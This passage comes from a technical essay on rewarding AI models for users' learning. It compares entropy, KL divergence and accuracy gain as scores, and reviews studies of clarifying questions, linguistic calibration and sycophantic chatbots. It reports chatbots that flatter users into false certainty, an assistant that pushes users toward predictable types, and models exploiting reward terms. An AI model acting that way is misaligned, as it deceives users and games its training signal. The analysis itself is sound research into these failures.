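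Bai and colleagues note that suggesting a film and asking for the user's opinion can reveal as much as a general question about taste. The suggestion may also tell the user about a film they hadn't heard of, but the entropy score would measure only what the assistant learned.

### Curiosity about the user

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, keep the approval reward and add a bonus for understanding the user better. Each simulated user has a hidden type, such as a student's learning style or an exerciser's age, personality and injuries. After each turn, a model updates its belief $b$ about the type, and the assistant receives

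$$R_t + \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the ordinary reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $\phi$ scores the belief. One version won 75.25% of comparisons with the baseline on how well it personalised the conversation.

Some choices of $\phi$ worked badly. When $\phi$ rewarded certainty about the user's type, whether or not the belief was correct, the assistant pushed users toward one type, which made them easier to predict. When the reward was the level of $\phi$ at each turn instead of its rise, conversations got longer, as expected. Without discounting, the rises add up to the final value of $\phi$ minus the starting value, so extra turns add no reward unless they improve the belief. A reward for the level is given again at every turn, even if the belief hasn't improved.

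A teacher who knows what a student already understands can choose better explanations, so this kind of curiosity could help an assistant inform people, depending on what it is curious about. To inform the user, an assistant mainly needs to know what the user already believes, and a reward for predicting preferences gives it little reason to find out. A tutor that correctly identified the Harvard physics students' preference for polished lectures, and lectured them, might earn more approval while teaching them less.

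### What a question is worth

Even good information about the user can be useless if it doesn't change what the assistant does. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues made this point about robots that learn what people want by showing them two movements and asking which they prefer. The standard method chooses the pair whose answer should reveal the most about the parameters describing the person's preferences. The researchers call this wasteful because many settings of the parameters lead to the same behavior. Likewise, if only one seat is left, a travel assistant could ask whether a customer cares more about legroom or the view. The answer would reduce its uncertainty about the customer, but the assistant would still book the same seat.

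Their alternative is to pick the comparison that will leave the remaining plausible descriptions of the person most in agreement about what to do. The developer decides what counts as agreement, such as ranking the options in the same order. If the developer cares about the parameters themselves, the method is the same as ordinary information gain. In simulations that included a robot arm feeding a patient, the new method was up to 85% better at learning preferences that carried over to a new setting.

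Asking also takes up the user's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that accounts for this during the conversation and needs no training. In its question-answering version, REVOIR lists five things the user might mean, simulates how the user would reply to a candidate question in each case, and estimates how good its answer would then be. It asks only if the expected quality after the reply, minus a penalty for the exchange, exceeds the value of answering now.

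The team also built a variant called REIGN that values certainty about the user's meaning instead of the quality of the answer. They tested both on ambiguous questions with an 8-billion-parameter model and simulated users. When the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, REVOIR's best correctness score was 0.553, with an average of 5.6 questions. REIGN's best was 0.540 with 5.3 questions, and it did no better with nine. Answering immediately scored 0.495. Few people would tolerate five questions before getting an answer, but REVOIR reached 0.537 with about two. When users could correct a bad answer, REIGN scored slightly higher, 0.58 to 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

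The eclipse conversation has the same problem. The assistant could have informed the user just as well, and sooner, by skipping its question and saying that a lunar eclipse is safe to watch with the naked eye while a solar one requires eclipse glasses. A reward for the assistant's certainty would still have given the unnecessary question a full bit of credit. A question would be worth asking if the user had wanted to know how much of a medicine to take, because the answer might depend on their age, weight and other prescriptions, and covering every case would make the part they needed hard to find.

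A developer who wants informed users could therefore keep REVOIR's rule and measure the benefit by what the user learns. A clarifying question would be rewarded only if it led to an explanation that taught the user more. A smaller reward for the question itself might still help early in training, as it did in *InfoPO*, provided its weight fell once the main reward could distinguish good attempts from bad ones. None of these systems tests what the user knows at the end, because they measure success by completed tasks, correct answers or satisfied preferences.

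## Being more certain and being more accurate

A developer who tests what the user believes at the end still has to turn the result into a score. The second premise of the case for replacement is that some formula rewards only true information. Three formulas are obvious candidates, but the same message can count as helping the user under one and harming them under another.

Let $p$ be the user's belief before a message, $q$ the belief after it, and $t$ the true answer. The candidates are

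$$\text{fall in entropy} = H(p) - H(q)$$

$$\text{size of the belief change} = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

$$\text{accuracy gain} = \log_2 q_t - \log_2 p_t$$

The second is the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one. Only the third depends on the true answer, $t$, so a developer can calculate the first two without knowing it.

### One user and three scores

Suppose a user thinks it 70% likely that antibiotics cure flu. They don't, because a virus causes flu and antibiotics act on bacteria. One assistant reassures the user, who becomes 99% sure. Another explains the difference between viruses and bacteria, and the user's confidence drops to 50%. A third explains it so well that the user's confidence drops to 1%.

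| | False reassurance (70% → 99%) | Partial correction (70% → 50%) | Full correction (70% → 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy before and after | 0.88 → 0.08 bits | 0.88 → 1.00 bits | 0.88 → 0.08 bits |
| Fall in entropy | 0.80 | –0.12 | 0.80 |
| Size of the belief change | 0.45 | 0.13 | 1.64 |
| Log probability of the truth | –1.74 → –6.64 | –1.74 → –1.00 | –1.74 → –0.01 |
| Accuracy gain | –4.91 | +0.74 | +1.72 |

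The fall in entropy is the same for the lie and the full correction, and it is negative for the partial correction. The KL formula also scores the lie above the partial correction. It scores the full correction highest, but only because that message surprised the user most. If the user had started out 70% sure of the truth, an assistant that made them 99% sure of the falsehood would have scored the same 1.64 bits. Of the three measures, only accuracy gain ranks the messages sensibly.

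Duersch and Catanach found the same fault using a program that reads handwritten digits (*Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, 2019). The program started with a 10% probability for each digit and, after seeing an image, assigned 95.2% to zero. The entropy and KL formulas both gave 3.02 bits, whether the image was labeled correctly or mislabeled "3", because neither formula uses the label. Accuracy gain was 3.25 bits with the correct label and –7.11 bits with the wrong one.

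Entropy also undervalues honest doubt, a problem philosophers noticed well before anyone proposed training chatbots on it. Roche and Shogenji's *Information and Inaccuracy* gives an example with five rival hypotheses, one with a probability of 60% and the others with 10% each. An experiment that lowers the favorite to 20%, level with its rivals, raises entropy by 0.55 bits. An experiment that swaps the favorite's probability with that of another hypothesis leaves entropy unchanged. Either result would be important to a scientist, but judged by entropy reduction, the first experiment is worse than one that changes nothing, and the second is no better.

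The psychologists Oaksford and Chater defended people's apparently useless choices in the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle, by showing that those choices were likely to reduce uncertainty. In 1996, Evans and Over objected that a fall in uncertainty does not measure how useful an observation is. Oaksford and Chater replied by switching to the KL formula.

Roche and Shogenji also defend the KL formula, arguing that it measures how much accuracy a person expects, after updating, to have gained. In the flu example, the reassured user is 99% sure of having gained 0.50 bits of accuracy and sees a 1% chance of having lost 4.91. The weighted average is 0.45 bits, the score in the table. This measure is reasonable for a scientist who has to judge a result using only their own information. It is much less reasonable as a reward for an assistant, because the assistant has just persuaded the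 person whose judgement sets the score.

*Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain* (Enßlin, 2025) calls the KL score the "apparent" gain and contrasts it with an "achieved" gain, which is judged by someone better informed than the listener. When that person is certain of the answer, the achieved gain is the accuracy gain in the table.

Accuracy gains also sum to the net change over a conversation. If a user's confidence goes from 50% to 90% and back to 50%, the two accuracy gains cancel, as do the two changes in entropy. The two KL scores are both positive, so they total 1.27 bits even though the user ends up where they started.

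### Why the formulas usually agree

Statisticians have used entropy to choose experiments for seventy years because, under the conditions they assume, the expected fall in entropy equals the expected gain in accuracy.

The proof is short. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that the user gives to each possible answer $\theta$, and let $a(m \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the assistant sends message $m$ when $\theta$ is true. The probability of receiving $m$ is then $P(m) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,a(m \mid \theta)$. If the user knows $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

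$$p(\theta \mid m) = \frac{p(\theta)\,a(m \mid \theta)}{P(m)}$$

The expected accuracy gain $G$ averages over the possible truths and the messages that each would produce:

$$G = \sum_{\theta,m} p(\theta)\,a(m \mid \theta)\,\big[\log_2 p(\theta \mid m) - \log_2 p(\theta)\big]$$

Bayes' rule lets us replace $p(\theta)\,a(m \mid \theta)$ with $P(m)\,p(\theta \mid m)$. The message probabilities add up to 1 for each $\theta$, so they drop out of the second term, and

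$$G = \sum_m P(m)\sum_\theta p(\theta \mid m)\log_2 p(\theta \mid m) - \sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta) = H(p) - \sum_m P(m)\,H(p \mid m)$$

The right-hand side is the expected information gain. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) states the same result in forecasting terms. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that whenever a measure of uncertainty and a measure of information come from the same decision problem, the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected amount of information, whether or not the measures use logarithms.

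In the medicine example from the first section, a user who was 90% sure that two medicines interact consulted a source that is right 90% of the time, for an expected information gain of 0.21 bits. If the medicines do interact, the user's expected accuracy gain is only 0.04 bits, because they mostly knew already. If the medicines don't interact, it is 1.79 bits. The average of these two gains, weighted by the user's initial 90% and 10% probabilities, is 0.21 bits, which matches the expected information gain.

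The two measures score individual messages very differently, though. When the source correctly contradicts the user, entropy rises by 0.53 bits while accuracy improves by 2.32, so accuracy gain would reward a correction that the entropy formula penalises.

The proof also assumes that the user's starting belief is the true chance of each answer. For one question with a fixed answer, like the one about flu, that chance is meaningless. Over many questions, the assumption means that the user is calibrated, so claims they think are 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. Systematically overconfident people don't meet this condition, even if they reason perfectly from their starting beliefs.

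### The step that fails

Now suppose the user is wrong about how the assistant chooses its messages. They still apply Bayes' rule, but with a mistaken version of $a$, and arrive at a belief $u(\theta \mid m)$ instead of $p(\theta \mid m)$. The substitution in the proof still works for the weights, which depend on what the assistant really does. But the logarithm now contains $u$, so the sum no longer turns into an entropy. What comes out is

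$$G = \text{EIG} - \sum_m P(m) \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid m)\log_2\frac{p(\theta \mid m)}{u(\theta \mid m)}$$

Here EIG is the information that the messages would have given a user who understood the assistant. The second term is an average KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it grows as the user's conclusions get further from what they should have been. When it is larger than the first term, the user ends up less accurate on average than before the conversation. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) uses an equivalent formula to calculate how much information an engineer can expect to lose by analysing an experiment with the wrong model.

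The simplest case is a source that always says "yes". A user who is undecided about whether the two medicines interact, and believes the source is right 90% of the time, becomes 90% confident that they do. Entropy falls by 0.53 bits, as it would with an honest source. But the message carried no information, so EIG is zero, and the accuracy gain averages −0.74 bits over the cases where the medicines do and don't interact. If the user takes a second "yes" as independent confirmation, their confidence rises to 98.8%. Entropy has then fallen by 0.91 bits in total, and the average accuracy gain is −2.19 bits.

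*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) explains why expected information gain is so fragile here. The calculation uses the assumption about how the data arise twice, first to predict which results will occur and then to work out what to conclude from them. A design can therefore look highly informative under the wrong assumption yet teach the experimenter little. A scientist can inspect the instrument, but a chatbot user has to guess how the chatbot picks what to tell them, and training on approval adjusts a chatbot in a direction the user may not suspect.

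### Confidence without progress

Two papers from February 2026 apply this to sycophantic chatbots. In one, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, an ideal reasoner mistakes examples chosen to fit a hypothesis for a fair sample. In the paper's model, the user names one hypothesis at random, with the probability they assign to it, and the chatbot draws an example from the cases that would occur if that hypothesis were true.

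Before the user picks a hypothesis, each possible example is exactly as likely as the user's beliefs predict, so on average those beliefs are the same after the exchange as before it. Across a large population of such users, the average probability given to the truth stays the same, even though each user becomes more certain of the hypothesis they named.

Under the logarithmic score, this result is worse than if users' beliefs had not changed. Suppose everyone in a population puts 30% on the truth at first and talks to such a chatbot until they are 99% sure of something. Since the average probability on the truth has to stay at 30%, about 30% of them end up sure of the truth and 70% sure of a falsehood. Everyone's entropy has fallen by 0.80 bits, so a developer who rewarded that fall would count every user as a success, but the average log probability of the truth has dropped from –1.74 to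 about –4.7.

The researchers tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a variant of another Peter Wason puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Someone who had guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 if the chatbot had been told to confirm the guess, or 2-8-14 if it had been told to contradict it.

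| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about this (default behavior) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | –20.6 points |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | –56.8 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but no instructions about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of the participants in it found the rule.

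The group that lost the most confidence was the most likely to find the rule, and the two groups that gained confidence did worst. Rewarding the chatbots for users' certainty would have ranked them in nearly the reverse order of how well their users did. The default chatbot, which was not told to flatter anyone, produced about the same results as the one told to confirm guesses. A fact-checker would have found no errors in the confirming sequences, since the instructions required every one to fit the true rule.

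The gap in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant, although the gap between the default chatbot and random sequences was. About 16% of the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. The confidence figures compare a rating of the first guess with a rating of the third, which may be a different guess, so they don't track belief in any single claim. The task took about five minutes, and participants had nothing at stake. People may defend a guess about numbers less stubbornly than a belief about their health or politics, or they may be harder to mislead on subjects they know something about.

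### How much sycophancy it takes

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test how the outcome depends on the share of replies that are sycophantic. Equations represent both the user and the chatbot. The user considers a question with two possible answers and starts out thinking each is equally likely. Each round, the user voices an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them.

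An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply is the claim, true or false, that will most increase the user's belief in the opinion they just voiced. The team varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophe if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

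Catastrophes were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and they rose steadily to half of all conversations when every reply was. In the other half, users became just as sure of the truth because they had happened to voice the correct opinion early on. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, the entropy formula would give every conversation a reward of at least 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1. If every user stopped at 99% certainty, their average accuracy gain would be –2.3 bits.

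A comparison chatbot made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused catastrophes, but significantly fewer at every setting. False claims therefore did more harm when they followed the user's opinion, because a user who drifted toward the wrong answer then received more support for it.

As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that 50% to 70% of leading models' responses were sycophantic. The estimate comes from tests on older models, and it is hard to know how well it matches the share in the simulation.

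The team then tried two remedies. One forbade false claims, so a sycophantic chatbot could only choose which true evidence to report. Catastrophes became less common, but they still increased with the share of sycophantic replies, and the increase was again significant when one reply in ten was sycophantic.

True evidence is enough to mislead the user. When the user voices the false answer, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it ($1 - 0.6^2$), so a fully sycophantic chatbot would report supporting evidence in 64% of those rounds. A user who believes the chatbot is impartial expects to see such evidence 40% of the time if the answer is false and 60% of the time if it is true, so 64% looks like strong support. A reward for factual accuracy would not penalize any of these replies, but a reward for accuracy gain would, because it depends on what the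 user ends up believing.

### Users who know about the bias

The other remedy was to warn the user. The informed user in the simulation knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies and is unsure only how often the chatbot is sycophantic. After every reply, this user updates their beliefs about both the question and the chatbot.

Warning users helped a great deal, reducing catastrophes at every setting. Users on average learned how sycophantic their chatbot was, and when it was very sycophantic, they stopped relying on it and their beliefs stayed near 50/50. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, catastrophes were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, because enough replies were informative for users to keep listening.

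When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, catastrophes were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot if at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. Against an informed user, the chatbot limited to true evidence did more damage than the one that could lie. They suggest that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces than fabrications.

These results don't contradict the proof. If the user understands the chatbot and has the right prior, their *expected* accuracy gain can't be negative. Particular conversations can still go badly, but there is a limit on how often. To move from 50% to 99% on a false answer, a user needs evidence that is 99 times likelier if the answer is true than if it is false. Such evidence can appear in at most one conversation in 99. So averaged over the levels of sycophancy the informed user initially thought possible, the rate of catastrophe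 can't exceed about 1%. This limit doesn't apply to a user who wrongly trusts the chatbot, which is how the rate for them could reach 50%.

The informed user is also an ideal reasoner who starts with a correct description of the chatbot's strategy, so real users should do worse.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a relationship conflict with a chatbot. Warnings changed what participants thought of a sycophantic chatbot, but no version of the warning made them meaningfully more willing to repair the relationship or less convinced that they had been in the right. This suggests that knowing about a bias and correcting for it are separate skills. The experiment can't show whether participants' beliefs became less accurate, because there is no objective way to establish who was right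 in a quarrel.

Abdulsamad and colleagues derive a cruder defence for experimenters who distrust their model. Before applying Bayes' rule, the experimenter raises the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the undecided user who hears "yes" from a supposedly 90% reliable source would move to 75% instead of 90%. If the source always says "yes", this reduces the average loss of accuracy from 0.74 bits to 0.21. But the user also learns less from an honest source, and has to choose the power before knowing whether the source is honest.

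### Do real conversations follow the models?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to chat logs from people who had developed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. The users endorsed the delusion in 15.3% of their messages and the chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. A model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot didn't influence the user. This is consistent with the feedback loop in the simulation. But the logs come from people who became deluded, so they can't show how often such loops begin, and a good fit doesn't prove that the chatbot's messages changed anyone's mind.

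In the user studies by Naveed and Fain, people discussed everyday matters with versions of a chatbot that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions. The studies therefore did not find the larger rise that both models predict for sycophantic chatbots, at least in conversations of three or four exchanges. One possible reason is that these users could draw on their own knowledge, whereas participants in the number puzzle depended on the chatbot for all new evidence.

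This result is still a problem for a developer choosing a reward. A reward for confidence would barely have distinguished an objective assistant from a flattering one here, and in the number puzzle it would have favored the flattering one.

### What accuracy gain needs

The second premise therefore holds for accuracy gain. The score is positive only when the user gives the truth a higher probability than before, so becoming more confident in a wrong answer cannot raise it. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, which will matter once a model is trained to maximize the score. But accuracy gain requires two things that the entropy formula does not.

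Rewarding an assistant for what users learn requires a correct answer key. In the digit example of Duersch and Catanach, a good prediction lost 7.11 bits because of one wrong label, more than it would have earned from two correct ones. An assistant that brings a user to the truth would receive the same kind of penalty wherever the key is wrong. Enßlin points out that a listener who gives the truth a probability of zero has lost an infinite amount of information, because no later evidence can raise a Bayesian's probability above zero. A developer would have to cap the penalty, or a single user who claims to be certain of a wrong answer could outweigh the rest of the training data.

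When the correct answer is uncertain, Enßlin's achieved gain uses a better-informed person's probabilities as the answer key and averages the accuracy gain over them. If an expert is 90% sure that a claim is false, the assistant earns the most by leaving the user 90% sure too. Moving a user from 30% to 90% sure that it is false would earn 1.15 bits, while moving the same user from 30% to 99% would earn only 0.94. This helps with questions that experts have studied but not settled, but not with questions that have no answer key of any kind.

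Accuracy gain also requires measuring what the user believed beforehand, including which answer they favored. The entropy formula compares beliefs before and after too, but it uses only their strength. Entropy is the same for a user who is 70% sure that antibiotics cure flu and a user who is 70% sure that they don't, and both would give the same answer to "how sure are you?" Their accuracy gains would differ even if they ended up with the same belief. A user who ends up 60% sure of the truth has gained one bit if they started at 30%, but has lost 0.58 bits if they started at 90%.

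A developer comparing several answers given to the same simulated user doesn't need to measure the user's starting belief, because it is the same for every answer and cancels out. Real users each read one answer, and their beliefs have usually changed by the time they finish it. To score that answer by accuracy gain, the developer has to find out what the user believed before the assistant replied.

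## Training a model on its reader's forecasts

One way to avoid measuring the starting belief is to reward an assistant only for the belief its reader ends up with. Band and colleagues trained a model this way in 2024. Their goal was what they called linguistic calibration, which a model achieves when people who read its text make calibrated forecasts from it. In their example, a doctor reads a model's note about a patient, estimates how likely each diagnosis is and then chooses a treatment. A reward based on how the patient fared would be ideal, but that outcome is hard to trace back to the note, so they based the reward on the reader's estimate instead.

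### Scores that favor honest probabilities

Suppose a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right, given everything the model knows. A simple reward would be the probability that the doctor gives to the true answer after reading the model's note. If the note leaves the doctor at 60%, this reward averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the note leaves the doctor certain that the diagnosis is right, the reward averages 0.60, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

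The logarithm of that probability doesn't have this problem. Using natural logarithms, a note that leaves the doctor at 60% scores –0.67 on average, one that leaves them at 90% scores –0.98, and one that leaves them certain has an expected score of minus infinity. In general, a scoring rule $S$ is proper if no forecast $f$ has a higher expected score than the true probabilities $p$:

$$\sum_y p_y\,S(p,y) \;\ge\; \sum_y p_y\,S(f,y)$$

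The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $f = p$. The logarithm is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between forecast and outcome. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained to forecast events under different scoring rules, testing them on 965 new questions. The model trained on the logarithm had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error, while the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score.

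*AlphaBet* (2026), another paper on forecasting, separates two causes of poor forecasts. The forecaster may lack evidence, or may report a probability that the evidence doesn't support. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive for the second fault. It can teach a model to convey how unsure it is, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

Calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, measures the second fault. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ forecasts into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

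$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_j - \text{confidence}_j\big|$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of forecasts in group $j$. If 60 of 100 forecasts have 90% confidence but 75% accuracy, and the other 40 have 50% confidence and 50% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

Calibration helps a reader decide whether to trust an answer. If acting on a wrong answer costs $1 and looking it up costs $0.20, a reader who is 70% sure the answer is right should look it up, because acting has an expected cost of $0.30. With calibrated forecasts, that calculation is correct on average.

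But a calibrated text can still teach the reader very little. Suppose 60% of a set of claims are true. A text that leaves the reader 60% confident in every claim has an ECE of zero and an average logarithmic score of –0.67. A text that leaves the reader 90% confident in half the claims and 30% confident in the rest also has an ECE of zero if 90% of the first half and 30% of the second are true, but it scores –0.47. The logarithmic score is a better reward than ECE because it rewards both calibration and helping the reader tell true claims from false ones.

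### From a trivia question to a reward

Band and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia with known answers. One question asks for the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel on a ship. Claude 2 turned each question into an open-ended request, such as writing a paragraph about that book.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. Such models often state false claims with complete confidence, so the researchers first trained it to express doubt. For each of 10,000 requests, the model wrote eight paragraphs, and Claude merged them into one, adding statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight named *Treasure Island*, the merged paragraph might call it 75% likely. The researchers then trained the model to write such merged paragraphs directly.

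In the second stage, the model wrote paragraphs for another set of 40,000 questions. A reader received each paragraph with its question and assigned probabilities to the possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. After training, the model's paragraph about the apple barrel gave *Treasure Island*, the right answer, a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%. If a reader adopted those probabilities, the reward would be $\ln 0.75 \approx -0.29$.

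Calling Claude for every paragraph during training would have been slow and expensive, so the team trained two smaller models to imitate its forecasts, using 20,000 questions, and used them as the reader instead. The first, with 3 billion parameters, listed every answer the paragraph offered. The second, with 7 billion, gave each listed answer a probability, and any answer not on the list got zero. The researchers call this pair a surrogate reader. They argue that small models are sufficient because reading is much easier than knowing the answer, especially when the paragraph states percentages.

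The second model judged each answer separately, so its probabilities didn't have to add up to 1. A model in training could have exploited this by making several answers sound very likely at once. The reward therefore included a normalisation term:

$$R = \ln f_t - \lambda\,\Big|1 - \sum_y f_y\Big|$$

where $f_y$ is the surrogate's probability for answer $y$, $t$ is the true answer and $\lambda$ was 5. Suppose the model can't choose between two books. If the paragraph makes each one 50% likely, $R$ is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If it makes each one sound 90% likely, the first term improves to –0.11, but the probabilities now add up to 1.8 and the penalty is 4, so $R$ falls to –4.11.

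The rule stays strictly proper for any $\lambda$ above 1. Multiplying all the probabilities by some $Z$ greater than 1 adds $\ln Z$ to the reward but subtracts $\lambda(Z-1)$, which is larger because $\ln Z$ never exceeds $Z-1$.

The team also treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which limited the first term's loss to 9.2. Accuracy gain needs a cap like this in practice. The cap makes the rule slightly improper, but only for answers with a true chance of a few in ten thousand.

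Finally, the surrogate only imitates Claude, which itself stands in for a person, so the reward included a KL penalty, like InstructGPT's, for drifting from the model that the first stage produced.

### Results with simulated and human readers

The main comparison was with a Llama 2 7B model trained for factuality on the same questions. Its reward was a prediction of whether the paragraph gave the correct answer, with no credit for expressing doubt. The table gives each model's accuracy, followed by its ECE. SciQ contains school and college science questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions written by experts. Claude was the reader in every row except the second.

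| Test | Trained for factuality | First stage only | Trained on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

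The model trained on forecasts had by far the lowest calibration error, and its accuracy on questions was about the same. One Jeopardy question asked what Hiram Percy Maxim, who also invented the car muffler, invented for guns. The answer was the silencer, but the factuality model described a machine gun. The forecast-trained model gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. A reader who took its top answer would also have been wrong, but would have had good reason to check.

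The factuality model is a weak baseline for calibration, though. It never learned to express doubt, so the researchers scored it as 100% confident throughout, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. Comparing the second stage with the first tests the reward better. The first stage, which used no forecasts, lowered ECE on TriviaQA to 0.166. The second stage cut that by about a third and raised accuracy by nearly four points. It helped much less on BioASQ, where an ECE of 0.342 with 39% accuracy means that readers were still far too confident.

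The results also show why calibration isn't enough. GPT-4, a much larger model of the time, reached 77.7% accuracy on TriviaQA with an ECE of 0.212 when asked to state its uncertainty. Its readers would have been less well calibrated than those of the small model but right more often. The average logarithmic score, which the training was meant to improve, would combine calibration and accuracy. The researchers didn't report it because readers sometimes gave the true answer a probability of zero, and one such case makes the average infinite.

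In the biographies, a program checked every claim instead of one answer per paragraph. The model had never trained on this task, so its lower calibration error is good evidence that its training in expressing uncertainty carried over. The higher accuracy is less impressive because the models may have made more claims that were true but imprecise, as Band and colleagues suggest, and a vague claim usually tells the reader less.

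The human test covered 1,008 questions, with a paragraph from each of the three models. The researchers showed readers the correct answer and told them to interpret each paragraph literally. The readers recorded the probability each paragraph gave its top answer and whether that answer was right. The researchers had chosen 15 readers from 117 people using two rounds of unambiguous examples, and dropped five when their agreement with Claude fell. This tests whether careful people find the same probabilities in a text as a model does, but not whether they would believe those probabilities.

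Most of the confidence statements were percentages, which leave little to interpret. Ordinary assistants more often write "probably" or "I believe". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and Yu, 2026) treats such a phrase as a range of probabilities, because different readers understand it differently. A model trained on one reader's interpretation of "probably" could mislead another reader.

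### The belief reached and the gain

Both simulated and human readers were told to ignore what they already knew about the answer. That makes sense for testing the text, but it means the reward depends on what the reader ends up believing, not on how much they learned. A paragraph that leaves its reader 75% sure of *Treasure Island* gets a reward of –0.29 whether that reader started with no idea or was already 99% sure. The reward therefore gives the model no reason to find out what the user already knows or to omit it.

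The other limitation is that training used trivia questions, which have short, already checked answers, and each training request was only a rewording of the question the reader later had to answer. A real user may ask about a medicine today and next week face a decision that wasn't part of the request. Band and colleagues recommend collecting more representative questions, but many requests would still have no checked answer.

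When the reader is a model, the first limitation is easy to remove. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, train a model to keep a short running summary of a long document or conversation for another model to use. A third model, the critic, estimates how probable the summary makes the information needed later, and the reward subtracts the critic's estimate without the summary:

$$\log q(Y \mid z) - \log q(Y)$$

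$Y$ is the information needed and $z$ is the summary. This difference is the accuracy gain, with the critic's probabilities as the belief. Jeong and colleagues subtract the second term because a summary would otherwise score well whenever $Y$ was easy to guess. *OPOD* (2026) uses the same difference to reward a student model's reasoning, so the reward is higher when the reasoning raises the probability a teacher model gives to the correct answer.

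*MaxIM* also warns that a summarizer rewarded only for prediction could invent plausible text that happens to point to the right answer but has no support in the document. It therefore adds a second reward term, which favors summaries that depend on what the model read.

Measuring what people learn from a text requires testing them before and after they read it. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) did this with readers of science news and included an "I do not know" option to separate ignorance from false belief. In a first study, 30 science and engineering undergraduates went from 21% correct to 75% after reading a paper's abstract. They reached 80% with a professional news article but only 49% with a social media post.

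The team then built a simulated reader and used it to select generated articles that seemed to teach something. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the selected articles and compared it with a more elaborate news generator built on the same base model. People scored 88.1% after reading the trained model's articles and 85.5% after reading the other generator's. But the first group had started slightly higher, so the raw gains were 45.7 and 44.6 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Measured as a share of the possible improvement, the trained model's advantage was narrowly statistically significant.

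People also preferred the trained model's article in 87% of direct comparisons. So the trained model did better on both approval and learning, although the difference in approval was much clearer. Soós and colleagues left it to future work to train a model directly on the simulated gain, partly because the model might overfit to the questions or to quirks of the simulated reader.

### Explanations that a student model can learn from

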